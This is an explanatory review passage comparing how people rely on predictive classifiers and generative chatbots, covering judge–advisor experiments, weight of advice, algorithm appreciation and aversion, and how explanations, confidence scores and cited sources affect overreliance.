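# Human Reliance on Predictive Models and on Generative AI Compared

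## The two kinds of system and the loop from belief to reliance

Reliance on AI is the extent to which a person's decision or text follows the output of an AI system. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments with predictive models, which take in a case and return a label, a score or a number. Many people now use generative systems such as chatbots, which write new text on request. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the evidence comes from conventional tools, whose advice was often a binary or multiple-choice answer, and say it is unclear how far those findings extend to generative systems.

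A loan officer might use both kinds of tool to assess the same application. A classifier returns only the label "high risk". A chatbot writes four paragraphs that mention the applicant's thin savings and steady job, propose a guarantor, and conclude with "moderate concern". If she asks the chatbot again the next day, it may leave out the guarantor and call the concern serious. She has to decide how far to follow each tool's advice, but they give her quite different information to base that decision on.

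### What separates the two kinds of system

A predictive model is a function, *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the application form and *y* is the label. Because *f* stays fixed once training ends, the same form always gets the same label. Even when *y* is a probability, such as a "31% chance of default", the model returns the same 31% each time it gets that form. The uncertainty is about whether the applicant will default.

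A generative system draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the request and *c* is the context (earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's instructions and any attached documents). A language model builds *y* a fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, draws one, appends it and repeats, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the text. Output consistency is how often a system gives the same answer to a repeated request. It is 100% by construction for a fixed classifier but has to be measured for a chatbot. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) uses the term "generative variability" for variation in output, and adds that generative systems produce artifacts where older ones produce decisions or labels.

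Mathematically, though, *f* is a special case of *p* in which a single answer gets all the probability. A language model that always takes the most probable next fragment comes close to being a function. The formal difference is therefore a matter of degree, and it is only one of the differences between the officer's two tools.

"System type" covers several differences at once. The chatbot's answer is sampled and open-ended. It can be right about the debts and wrong about the employer, so the whole answer can't simply be called correct. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, stress that users can take some of such advice and leave the rest, and that judging the quality of the result is often partly subjective. The chatbot also serves many tasks, so the officer may apply an opinion she formed while it drafted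 her letters to its advice on credit risk. It writes fluently even when its analysis is poor.

Generative AI also converses with its users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives reasons why conversation could affect trust either way, since it carries more information about an adviser's competence but also leaves more room for rhetoric and appeals to authority. Conversation also makes blame harder to assign, because the officer wrote the request herself and, as Anthis and colleagues note, users often cannot tell whether they or the tool caused an error. Generative AI is also better known. Nearly everyone has heard something about chatbots, while few people have heard anything about a bank's in-house classifier. In slides for a talk, Kim lists "public excitement" among the things that set generative AI apart, along with natural language, interactivity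 and general purpose.

None of these features belongs strictly to one type. In *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), participants worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a goal, then saw the mean of 20 answers from a GPT model. They received a single fixed number, much as they would have from a predictive model. Colombatto and colleagues had GPT-4 write event plans while designing their experiment, then showed every participant the same stored text. The text was open-ended and fluent, but participants could not see it vary or argue with it. People can also use language models directly as forecasters, on tasks the models were not trained for. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that this leaves users unsure how well the model will do on the task.

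Predictive models stay fixed only until someone retrains them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, trained a credit-risk classifier on 200 examples and then a second version on 5,000. The second version was better overall, but it correctly classified only 66% of the cases the first had got right when both were logistic regression models, and only 63% when both were neural networks. For a loan officer who had learned which of the first version's flags to believe, about a third of that knowledge would have stopped applying without notice. In a game the same researchers ran with human players, an update that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% but introduced new kinds of error left players scoring worse than they did with no update.

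These differences make a simple comparison of "classifier" with "chatbot" hard to interpret. If people behave differently with the two, the cause could be sampling, fluency, reputation or any other difference between the systems. An experiment with stored GPT text can show how people respond to long, fluent answers, but not how they respond to answers that vary each time they are generated.

### The loop

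Reliance is easier to study as a cycle than as a single choice. The officer starts with an expectation about the tool, sees an answer, and judges whether it looks right. Later she may get feedback, for instance when a borrower misses payments. She then revises her belief about the tool, which helps determine whether she relies on it next time.

Bansal and colleagues describe this loop compactly for predictive models. The environment supplies an input *x*, the system suggests *h*(*x*), the person makes a decision, and the environment returns a reward. The person learns a mental model *m*(*x*), which marks each input as one where she does or doesn't trust the system. This suits a classifier, because *h*(*x*) is always the same for a given *x*. With a chatbot, *m* would also have to cover the wording of her request and the randomness of the output, and it isn't obvious that anyone could learn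 that from a few dozen cases.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) covered most of the loop from belief to reliance in every trial. Their 240 participants did grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, ten trials each, with a simulated multipurpose assistant that gave scripted answers. In each trial, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right, chose whether to let it answer, saw its answer next to the correct one, and then made the estimate again.

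Such a record can be used to calculate two quantities, the updating rate and carryover. The updating rate is how far a belief moves after feedback, as a fraction of the move that Bayes' rule prescribes. If Bayes' rule would lower the officer's belief from 70% to 60% after an error and she lowers it only to 65%, her updating rate is one half, close to what Biswas and colleagues found. Carryover is how much a belief from one task, or about one system, affects expectations for the next. In their data, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next.

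Many experiments leave out part of the loop, usually on purpose. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) showed 240 people a series of individuals and asked them either to judge whether each one earned more than $50,000 or to delegate the case to a decision tree. Participants never saw the tree's predictions and got no feedback, so the study isolates the path from expectation to decision. The loop can also be incomplete outside the laboratory. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. Her only evidence about the system's accuracy may then be her own reading of its answer.

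### Belief, trust, reliance and efficacy

In everyday speech "she trusts the tool" covers several things that experiments measure separately. A belief about accuracy is an estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how likely the system's next answer is to be right. Trust is a reported willingness to depend on the system; Biswas and colleagues asked for agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I can rely on the system". Reliance is behaviour, which in their study meant the choice to let the AI answer. (The questionnaire item contains the word "rely" and still measures trust. This is a common source of confusion.)

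Trust and reliance do not always go together. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as the better source but still went to the AI, sometimes because nobody else was awake: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". This combination of low trust and high reliance would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

Reliance can also be good or bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the definitions in use, in which overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A person who accepts all the advice from a 95% accurate system will do well on average but still overrely in one case in twenty.

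Efficacy beliefs are beliefs about capability. Spitzer and Holstein, who take the idea from organisational psychology, separate self-efficacy (what I can do) from AI efficacy (what the system can do), and both from confidence, which concerns whether a single decision is correct. AI efficacy and belief about accuracy are nearly the same for a tool with a single job, but they can differ for a chatbot. The officer may consider the chatbot very capable with financial documents in general and still think it unlikely to be right about a family business with unusual accounts.

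The remaining efficacy belief is joint efficacy, a person's belief about what she and the system can do together. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) introduced it in *One Bad Apple* as "human-AI collective efficacy" to help explain how aversion to one algorithm spreads to others. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a related measure, people's confidence in decisions made after AI advice, which partly reflects how well they think they decide with the AI's help. That confidence tracked the AI's displayed confidence more closely than their initial self-confidence did, which suggests that joint efficacy is more than the sum of the other two beliefs.

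### The advice experiment

The most common way to measure reliance is the judge–advisor experiment, which psychologists first developed to study advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes three stages, in which the participant makes a first estimate, sees the AI's advice, and makes a final decision. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a similar multi-step procedure. Without the first estimate, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI followed its advice or already thought the same.

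When the estimates are numbers, the usual score is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer puts an applicant's chance of default at 10%, the model returns 30%, and she settles on 15%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

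The score can also indicate how precise she thinks the adviser is. If her estimate and the model's are both the truth plus independent noise, the best weight on the model is its share of the total precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of the noise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this relationship to infer a person's belief from the weight she gives the advice. For a weight *w*, the ratio *w* / (1 − *w*) is the precision she attributes to the advice relative to her own prior estimate. At 0.25 the ratio is one third, so the officer acts as if the model were a third as precise as she is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites 0.5 as generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice. That benchmark makes sense when the person and the adviser are equally accurate, but if the model is far more accurate than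 the officer, a weight of 0.5 is under-reliance.

The formula works poorly when the initial estimate is close to the advice. If the officer starts at 28%, sees advice of 30% and ends at 33%, her weight of advice is 2.5. If she had started at 30%, it would be undefined because the denominator would be zero. Some researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as *GPT has become financially literate* did.

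The arithmetic requires only a number, which need not come from a predictive model. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment from spring 2024 in which participants chose a portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Most moved in the recommended direction, kept considerable weight on their first judgement, and often made further changes that the AI had not proposed. People do much the same with advice from other people. But everyone in the experiment got AI advice, so it can't show whether another kind of adviser would have moved them more. Reliance on the officer's four paragraphs is harder still to measure because prose isn't numerical. It needs other measures, such as the textual similarity that Colombatto and colleagues computed.

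### Three possible answers

Findings from predictive models may also hold for generative ones. If so, people start from an expectation, proceed cautiously and penalize errors whether the advice is a label or an essay. Some evidence supports this. Anthis and colleagues found that people who had watched a diagram generator make more errors would pay less to use it, which is consistent with the older research.

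Another view is that the two differ in kind. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI is better understood as a set of distinct behaviours with different consequences for learning, and no longer as a quantity to match against accuracy. The officer might paste the chatbot's assessment into her file, use it as a checklist, or ask the chatbot to attack her own draft, and a single number between 0 and 1 would not distinguish these uses. The argument is strongest where the goal is learning. The paper cites an experiment in which AI-assisted writers improved their essays more than comparison groups did but gained no more knowledge. The argument seems weaker for lending, where the applicant either repays or doesn't, and accuracy still matters however the officer used the text.

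The third answer is that the same process runs with different parameters. Spitzer and Holstein's model of delegation shows what this would look like. A person's judgement of the AI on one case is a weighted average:

judgement on this case = α × general belief + (1 − α) × what the case itself suggests

If the officer rates the tool at 65% in general and this application looks like an 85% case, then α = 0.5 gives 75% and α = 0.8 gives 69%. Among participants who received no extra information about the data or the decision tree, a general belief 10 points higher was associated with case judgements 4.7 points higher. My guess is that α may well be larger with a chatbot, because it has no stable performance profile to compare a case with, so people have to rely on their general impression. Spitzer and Holstein say only that general beliefs may translate into case judgements differently for generative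 systems, and they call for studies that compare the two kinds of system to find the conditions under which their results hold.

The third answer is attractive but a little too easy, because anyone free to choose the parameters afterwards can fit almost any result, including the first answer, which is the case where the parameters are equal. To be useful, it has to predict beforehand which feature of the bundle changes which parameter, and in which direction. The second answer is better at any step that no setting of the parameters can describe, for instance where a text is half right but the rule allows only "correct" or "incorrect". The answer may also differ between steps of the loop: people could revise their beliefs about both kinds of system by the same rule, and still judge a paragraph in a way that has no equivalent for a label.

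## What people expect before they have seen the system work

The loan officer has expectations about both tools before either has assessed an application for her. Researchers usually measure such expectations by giving two groups the same advice, telling one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people, and comparing how far each group shifts its answers towards the advice. If neither group learns whether the advice was right, any difference between them must come from what they already believed about algorithms and people.

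### Predictive models

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran six experiments and mostly found that people follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. Lay participants did so when they made numerical estimates about a picture, forecast how popular songs would be, and forecast romantic attraction. The received view, which goes back at least to the 1970s, had been that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms even where algorithms predict better than people do.

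Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another adviser's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The officer judges applications for a living, so she resembles these professionals more than the students and online participants who supply most of the evidence.

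Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, measured the size of this preference in three experiments with 1,500 people. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds and received advice attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the advice was always the true count, and labelling it as algorithmic raised the weight of advice by about 0.11. The increase was about 0.07 in the second experiment, where each participant received both kinds of advice, and 0.06 in the third, where half the advice was double the true count. In each experiment, the gap was roughly 0.04 larger on harder pictures, and in the second the preference appeared only on those pictures.

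These effects are modest. If the officer puts an applicant's chance of default at 10% and the advice is 30%, an extra 0.11 of weight on the advice moves her final estimate by about two percentage points. But people leaned towards the algorithm even though the alternative was the average of thousands of guesses, which is often accurate.

The evidence that people distrust algorithms is more mixed than is often assumed. An influential 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion", and researchers often cite it as a finding about how much people use algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out in a footnote that the paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake, which comes later than the initial expectations discussed here.

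Medicine offers a better example of initial aversion. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported in 2019 that people always prefer a human medical provider to an artificial one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined the data and found that this held only when the two had equally good track records. When participants knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. The preference for a human therefore seems to break ties rather than rule out AI, at least when people see accuracy figures, which patients choosing a provider in real life usually don't.

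Castelo and colleagues argued in 2019 that people avoid algorithms more in tasks they regard as subjective. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, take this to imply that people would rather have humans compose songs and write news articles. Generative AI does this kind of work, so if the finding about predictive models also applied to it, people should start out warier of a chatbot that writes than of a classifier.

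### Generative systems

Lei, Yin and Zhang (2025), in *From Predictive to Generative AI*, extended the weight-of-advice method to generative AI to test whether aversion depends on the type of system. They call aversion to algorithmic advice the dominant finding for predictive AI, but they found appreciation when the AI was generative. They had proposed that people might trust generative AI more or feel less reactance, which is resistance to something that seems to restrict their freedom to choose. The results supported trust as the mediator, meaning that the type of system affects trust, which in turn affects how people treat the advice.

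That explanation is what one would expect for a famous product, since people have heard that chatbots write well and so report more trust and follow the advice. But the mediation result is weaker evidence than the experimental result it explains, because experimenters can randomly assign people to a type of system but normally measure trust by asking about it. People who expect good advice will probably both report trust and follow the advice, even if trust has no effect beyond that of the expectation.

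Lei and colleagues associate predictive AI with forecasting and generative AI with producing new content, so changing the type of AI tends to change the task as well. A manager who accepts a chatbot's slogan but ignores a model's sales forecast may just be more open to help with slogans. The reversal is therefore good evidence that aversion does not extend to everything called AI, but weaker evidence that aversion disappears because the system is generative.

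*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) also compared generative systems with an older kind, but found a difference in the opposite direction. In a preregistered experiment, 280 Italian participants read descriptions of six AI applications. Three generated content and three made recommendations, with one of each kind in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Participants rated each application from 1 to 7 on trust, willingness to comply with it, and two related questions. They never saw any output, so the ratings are a nearly pure measure of expectation.

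Guidi and colleagues had predicted that participants would trust the generative applications more because of the publicity around them. Participants instead gave the recommendation systems higher ratings on all four questions. The difference was clearest in personal relationships. In insurance it appeared for trust but not for compliance, and in medicine there was no detectable difference. Guidi and colleagues suggest that medicine showed no difference because the generative task was writing a diet plan, which looks much like a recommendation. If they are right, participants were responding to the task and paying little attention to the kind of system that did it.

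The area of use affected trust far more than the type of system did. Participants trusted AI most in insurance, somewhat less in medicine and much less in personal relationships. However, each area had only one generative and one recommendation task, so any of these differences could come from the particular tasks chosen.

Before giving their ratings, participants in the same experiment read a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu, to test whether reading about AI would change their expectations. The texts about AI made no reliable difference. Average willingness to comply was 4.25 after the history, 4.51 after the technical account and 4.30 after the recipe. However, participants' existing attitudes to AI predicted their ratings on every question. A paragraph on an onboarding screen probably won't do much to change an opinion that the officer has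 formed over several years of news and office talk.

Guidi and colleagues attribute the lower ratings for generative AI partly to people's greater familiarity with recommenders, which they use every day on streaming services and social media. Generative AI's fame may matter less in this comparison, because chatbots are perhaps no more familiar than recommenders.

The two results can both be true of the same person because they rest on different comparisons. Aversion and appreciation are measured against a human adviser, whereas Guidi and colleagues compared two kinds of AI without a human adviser. Suppose someone rates her trust in a recommender at 5 and in a human adviser at 6, and her trust in a text generator at 4 and in a human writer at 3. She is averse to the recommender and appreciates the text generator, even though she trusts the recommender more than the text generator.

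### The quality of the text and the name on it

To test whether people react differently to a prediction from a model than to one from a person, a researcher can show the same number with either label. But text written by generative AI differs in content from text written by people, so a preference for one may be a judgement of the writing and not an expectation about the writer.

Zhang and Gosline tested whether knowing a text's origin changes how people rate it. Ten professional content creators from a large consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, and ChatGPT-4 wrote its own versions from nearly identical instructions. The professionals also wrote pieces with ChatGPT's draft to work from, and ChatGPT wrote others with a professional's draft in its prompt. Online participants then rated the texts. One group was told nothing about the texts' origins, another knew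 that humans and AI were both involved but not who had written what, and a third knew the origin of every text.

Zhang and Gosline found that participants who did not know the texts' origins gave higher ratings to those that ChatGPT had written or finalised. Knowing the origins narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Ratings of purely human texts rose, while ratings of texts with any AI involvement stayed the same, even when a professional had the final say after reading an AI draft.

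The AI label did no harm even though advertising copy is about as subjective as commercial writing gets, which undercuts the prediction from the work on subjective tasks. The result is also a reason to read studies that use real AI advice with care. People may follow the AI's text more because it is better, and this will look like appreciation of AI. Researchers need ratings without labels to tell how much of the preference was there before anyone knew the author.

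### Rating advice and acting on it

Studies disagree partly because they ask people to do different things. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes decision-makers, who must accept or reject advice, from bystanders, who evaluate it without having to act on it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to follow them.

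The distinction helps explain Zhang and Gosline's result. Their participants were bystanders who did not have to run the campaign or stake anything on the advertisement. Given the meta-analysis, one would expect the absence of an AI penalty, but not the extra credit for human authors. The participants might have been more cautious if they had been spending their own advertising budget.

It explains the older experiments less well. In the study by Bogert and colleagues, people estimating crowd sizes had to give a final answer, and they moved further towards the algorithm than towards other people. One possible explanation from the meta-analysis is psychological distance. The preference for humans shrinks when a decision has little personal relevance, and counting strangers in a photograph has almost none. This could explain a weaker preference for humans but not a preference for algorithms,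 so something else must push people towards the algorithm in such tasks.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a second meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan (2025), covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. It explains the choice between AI and humans by whether people believe the AI is more capable than a person and whether they believe the decision calls for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, appreciation occurs only when people see the AI as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary; otherwise, they are averse to it. Counting a crowd meets both conditions, because a trained algorithm sounds capable and a count doesn't need to be personalised.

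This does not fit the medical data well if it is read as a strict rule. Diagnosis and treatment seem to call for personal attention, yet Pezzo and Beckstead found that people chose the AI once they knew it performed better. Participants may have decided that personal treatment mattered less than they had thought, or a large enough advantage in capability may make up for its absence. The two conditions seem more useful as factors to weigh against each other than as requirements that must both be met.

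They also suggest why generative AI might change people's initial expectations. People can complain that a classifier treats them as numbers because its labels are fixed. A chatbot responds to whatever the officer tells it about the applicant, so its treatment may seem more personal than that of older systems. This would make people more willing to accept its advice in the very areas where they used to insist on a human. Guidi and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, since participants gave AI low ratings in personal relationships and trusted the generative application there even less than the recommender.

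### Expectations that move with the date

People's opinions of ChatGPT have more reason to change from one year to the next than their opinions of an obscure classifier. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, ran a laboratory experiment at Osaka University that happens to show how much such changes can matter, because they collected data in 2023 and 2024 and again in 2025 with new advisers.

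Students read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2 (an early language model) and some by both. For each article, they estimated what percentage of the text a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and then gave a second estimate. They learned their results only after the last article, so how much they followed the advice depended on what they expected of the adviser and how plausible each estimate looked.

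Participants gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice as much weight as advice from fellow students, although the two were almost equally accurate. The weight of advice averaged 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for the students. On an accuracy scale where a perfect estimate scores 1 and always answering 50% scores about 0.60, ChatGPT's advice averaged 0.721 and the students' advice 0.719, a difference participants could not have noticed.

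In 2025 Fu and Hanaki added advice from university linguists and repeated the ChatGPT condition with new students. Participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's advice that year and 0.59 in the earlier sessions. The ranking of the linguists and ChatGPT therefore depends on which ChatGPT figure one uses.

This reversal should be treated with caution. Fu and Hanaki did not test the linguists in the earlier sessions, so we don't know how much weight participants would have given their advice then. In 2025 participants also answered questions about their beliefs before the task instead of after it, which may have made them think harder about the adviser. The gap between experts and ChatGPT in 2025 is also small, at about 0.05, and the test that found it significant appears to treat each participant's 30 answers as independent. Regressions in the same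 paper that allow for similarity among a participant's answers give a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05 for each adviser's effect, about the same size as the gap. ChatGPT's lead over fellow students is a more reliable finding, because it is several times its standard error in both periods.

The weight students gave ChatGPT's advice rose from November 2023 to October 2024, then fell in 2025 to a level not clearly different from where it started. Over the same period, their use of ChatGPT climbed from 1.2 days a week to 2.1 and then 3.0. If familiarity alone produced trust, the weight should have kept rising. Frequent users in the experiment also gave the advice no more weight than occasional users did.

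People's beliefs about this particular task better predicted how much they relied on the advice. Among the 2025 participants who received ChatGPT's advice, those who had said beforehand that AI would do better than humans gave it about 0.22 more weight than the rest. This is twice the largest effect of the algorithm label in the crowd-counting experiments. Someone can use a chatbot every day for letters and still doubt that it can spot machine-written news, and her decisions reflect that doubt.

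### Whether the label or the task makes the difference

In the Osaka experiment, Fu and Hanaki told GPT-4, a generative system, to return only a whole number from 0 to 100. Participants therefore received the kind of answer that a predictive model gives, from a source they knew as a chatbot. This removes fluent prose, partial correctness and conversation from the comparison, but keeps the chatbot's name. Participants still favoured the AI over other people, as participants had in the crowd-counting experiments with an unnamed algorithm. For numerical questions with a correct answer, the direction of the initial preference seems to be the same for predictive and generative systems.

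ChatGPT's lead over fellow students was 0.27 in the earlier sessions and 0.18 in 2025, larger than the algorithm's lead of 0.06 to 0.11 in the crowd-counting experiments. The algorithm was compared with the average of 5,000 people, whereas ChatGPT was compared with one student. A single student deserves less weight than a large crowd, which could explain the whole difference even if people trust the name ChatGPT no more than the word "algorithm". Students may also have thought that a language model would be unusually good at recognising another language model's writing.

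For tasks without a correct answer, the evidence does not yet show even whether people view generative AI more or less favorably than predictive AI. Lei and colleagues found that generative AI fares better against human advisers than predictive AI does, while Guidi and colleagues found that people trust it less than recommenders. In both cases, the task could explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the system, an experiment would have to give a chatbot and a classifier the same task and the same form of answer. Without such a test, the officer's different expectations of the two tools are as likely to come from her opinions of credit scoring and letter-writing as from how the tools work.

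## How people judge whether an answer is right

The loan officer's expectations guide her only until she sees the first answer. She then has to judge whether that answer is right, and her two tools give her different evidence for doing so.

The chatbot's mistakes seem easier to catch than the classifier's, because she can check more of what it tells her. The classifier returns "high risk". Some classifiers also show a confidence score, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on similar applicants", and a list of the features that pushed the prediction up or down. She can compare these with her own reading of the file, but they contain little she could look up. The chatbot's four paragraphs contain reasons, hedges and perhaps links to sources, and she can look up many of the claims in them. If the chatbot says the applicant has $900 in savings, she can open the bank statement.

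"Explanation" also means something different for each tool. A classifier's explanation is a list of features that software calculates from the model to describe how it reached its prediction. A chatbot's explanation is further text generated to support the answer, and it may not describe how the system produced that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) interviewed ChatGPT users, many of whom took its explanations as descriptions of how it produced its answers.

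### Confidence scores and feature lists

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in census data earned more than $50,000. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half had to choose without seeing the model's prediction. Some participants also saw how often the model was right on similar individuals.

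As the designers of the confidence score hoped, people who saw it went with the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without it trusted the model about equally on easy and hard cases. But seeing the score did not make people's final predictions more accurate. Knowing that a model may be wrong helps only if the person has a better answer, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

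In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The chart had no visible effect, but with only nine participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence, reporting studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not add to the gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

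In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading an explanation, yet their confidence rose. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every answer.

Conversation seems to increase overreliance. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational interface. People who could converse with the system understood it better and trusted it more, but users of both interfaces overrelied on it, and overreliance was greater when a language model powered the conversation.

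### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues first ran a small study of what people look at in a chatbot's answer. Sixteen people thought aloud in June 2024 while each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo. They could send any number of messages but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and it gave no answer in one. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right responses and nine of the 13 wrong ones. They then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell.

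Participants who noticed that an answer was wrong had often checked a source. One asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking a source. Participants also grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself within one response or between responses.

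Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 people in a preregistered experiment. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once, and received no feedback on whether Theta's answers were right.

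| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with bare answers that were wrong than with those that were right. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

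Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and overreliance. The evidence for overreliance is weaker, because with 308 judgements in each cell, a rise of 5 points is only about one and a half standard errors. When the answer was wrong, explanations clearly raised people's confidence, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

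Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers. With Theta right half the time, participants' overall accuracy was 44.5% with answers alone, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. But the ranking depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and agreement rates stayed the same, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite sources that are invented or inaccurate.

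Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions but noticed them in the material, so the difference could come from the three questions involved rather than the contradictions.

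### Do explanations create false trust?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared kinds of explanation on problems that participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They showed high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before answering. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

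There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
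| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. The increase was about 4 points, but each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements and has a standard error of about 5 points. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones.

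Together with the results from Theta, this suggests that a chatbot's explanations carry some information about whether the answer is right, though people pick up only a little of it. Showing people arguments for and against the answer looks promising, since they accepted wrong answers least often in that condition, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

Participants were poor judges of which reasoning traces helped them. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers that came with it and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

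### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model also has a kind of confidence score, which is the probability it gave to the answer it chose. Researchers can read this score, but users rarely see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared it with the confidence of people who read the model's explanation.

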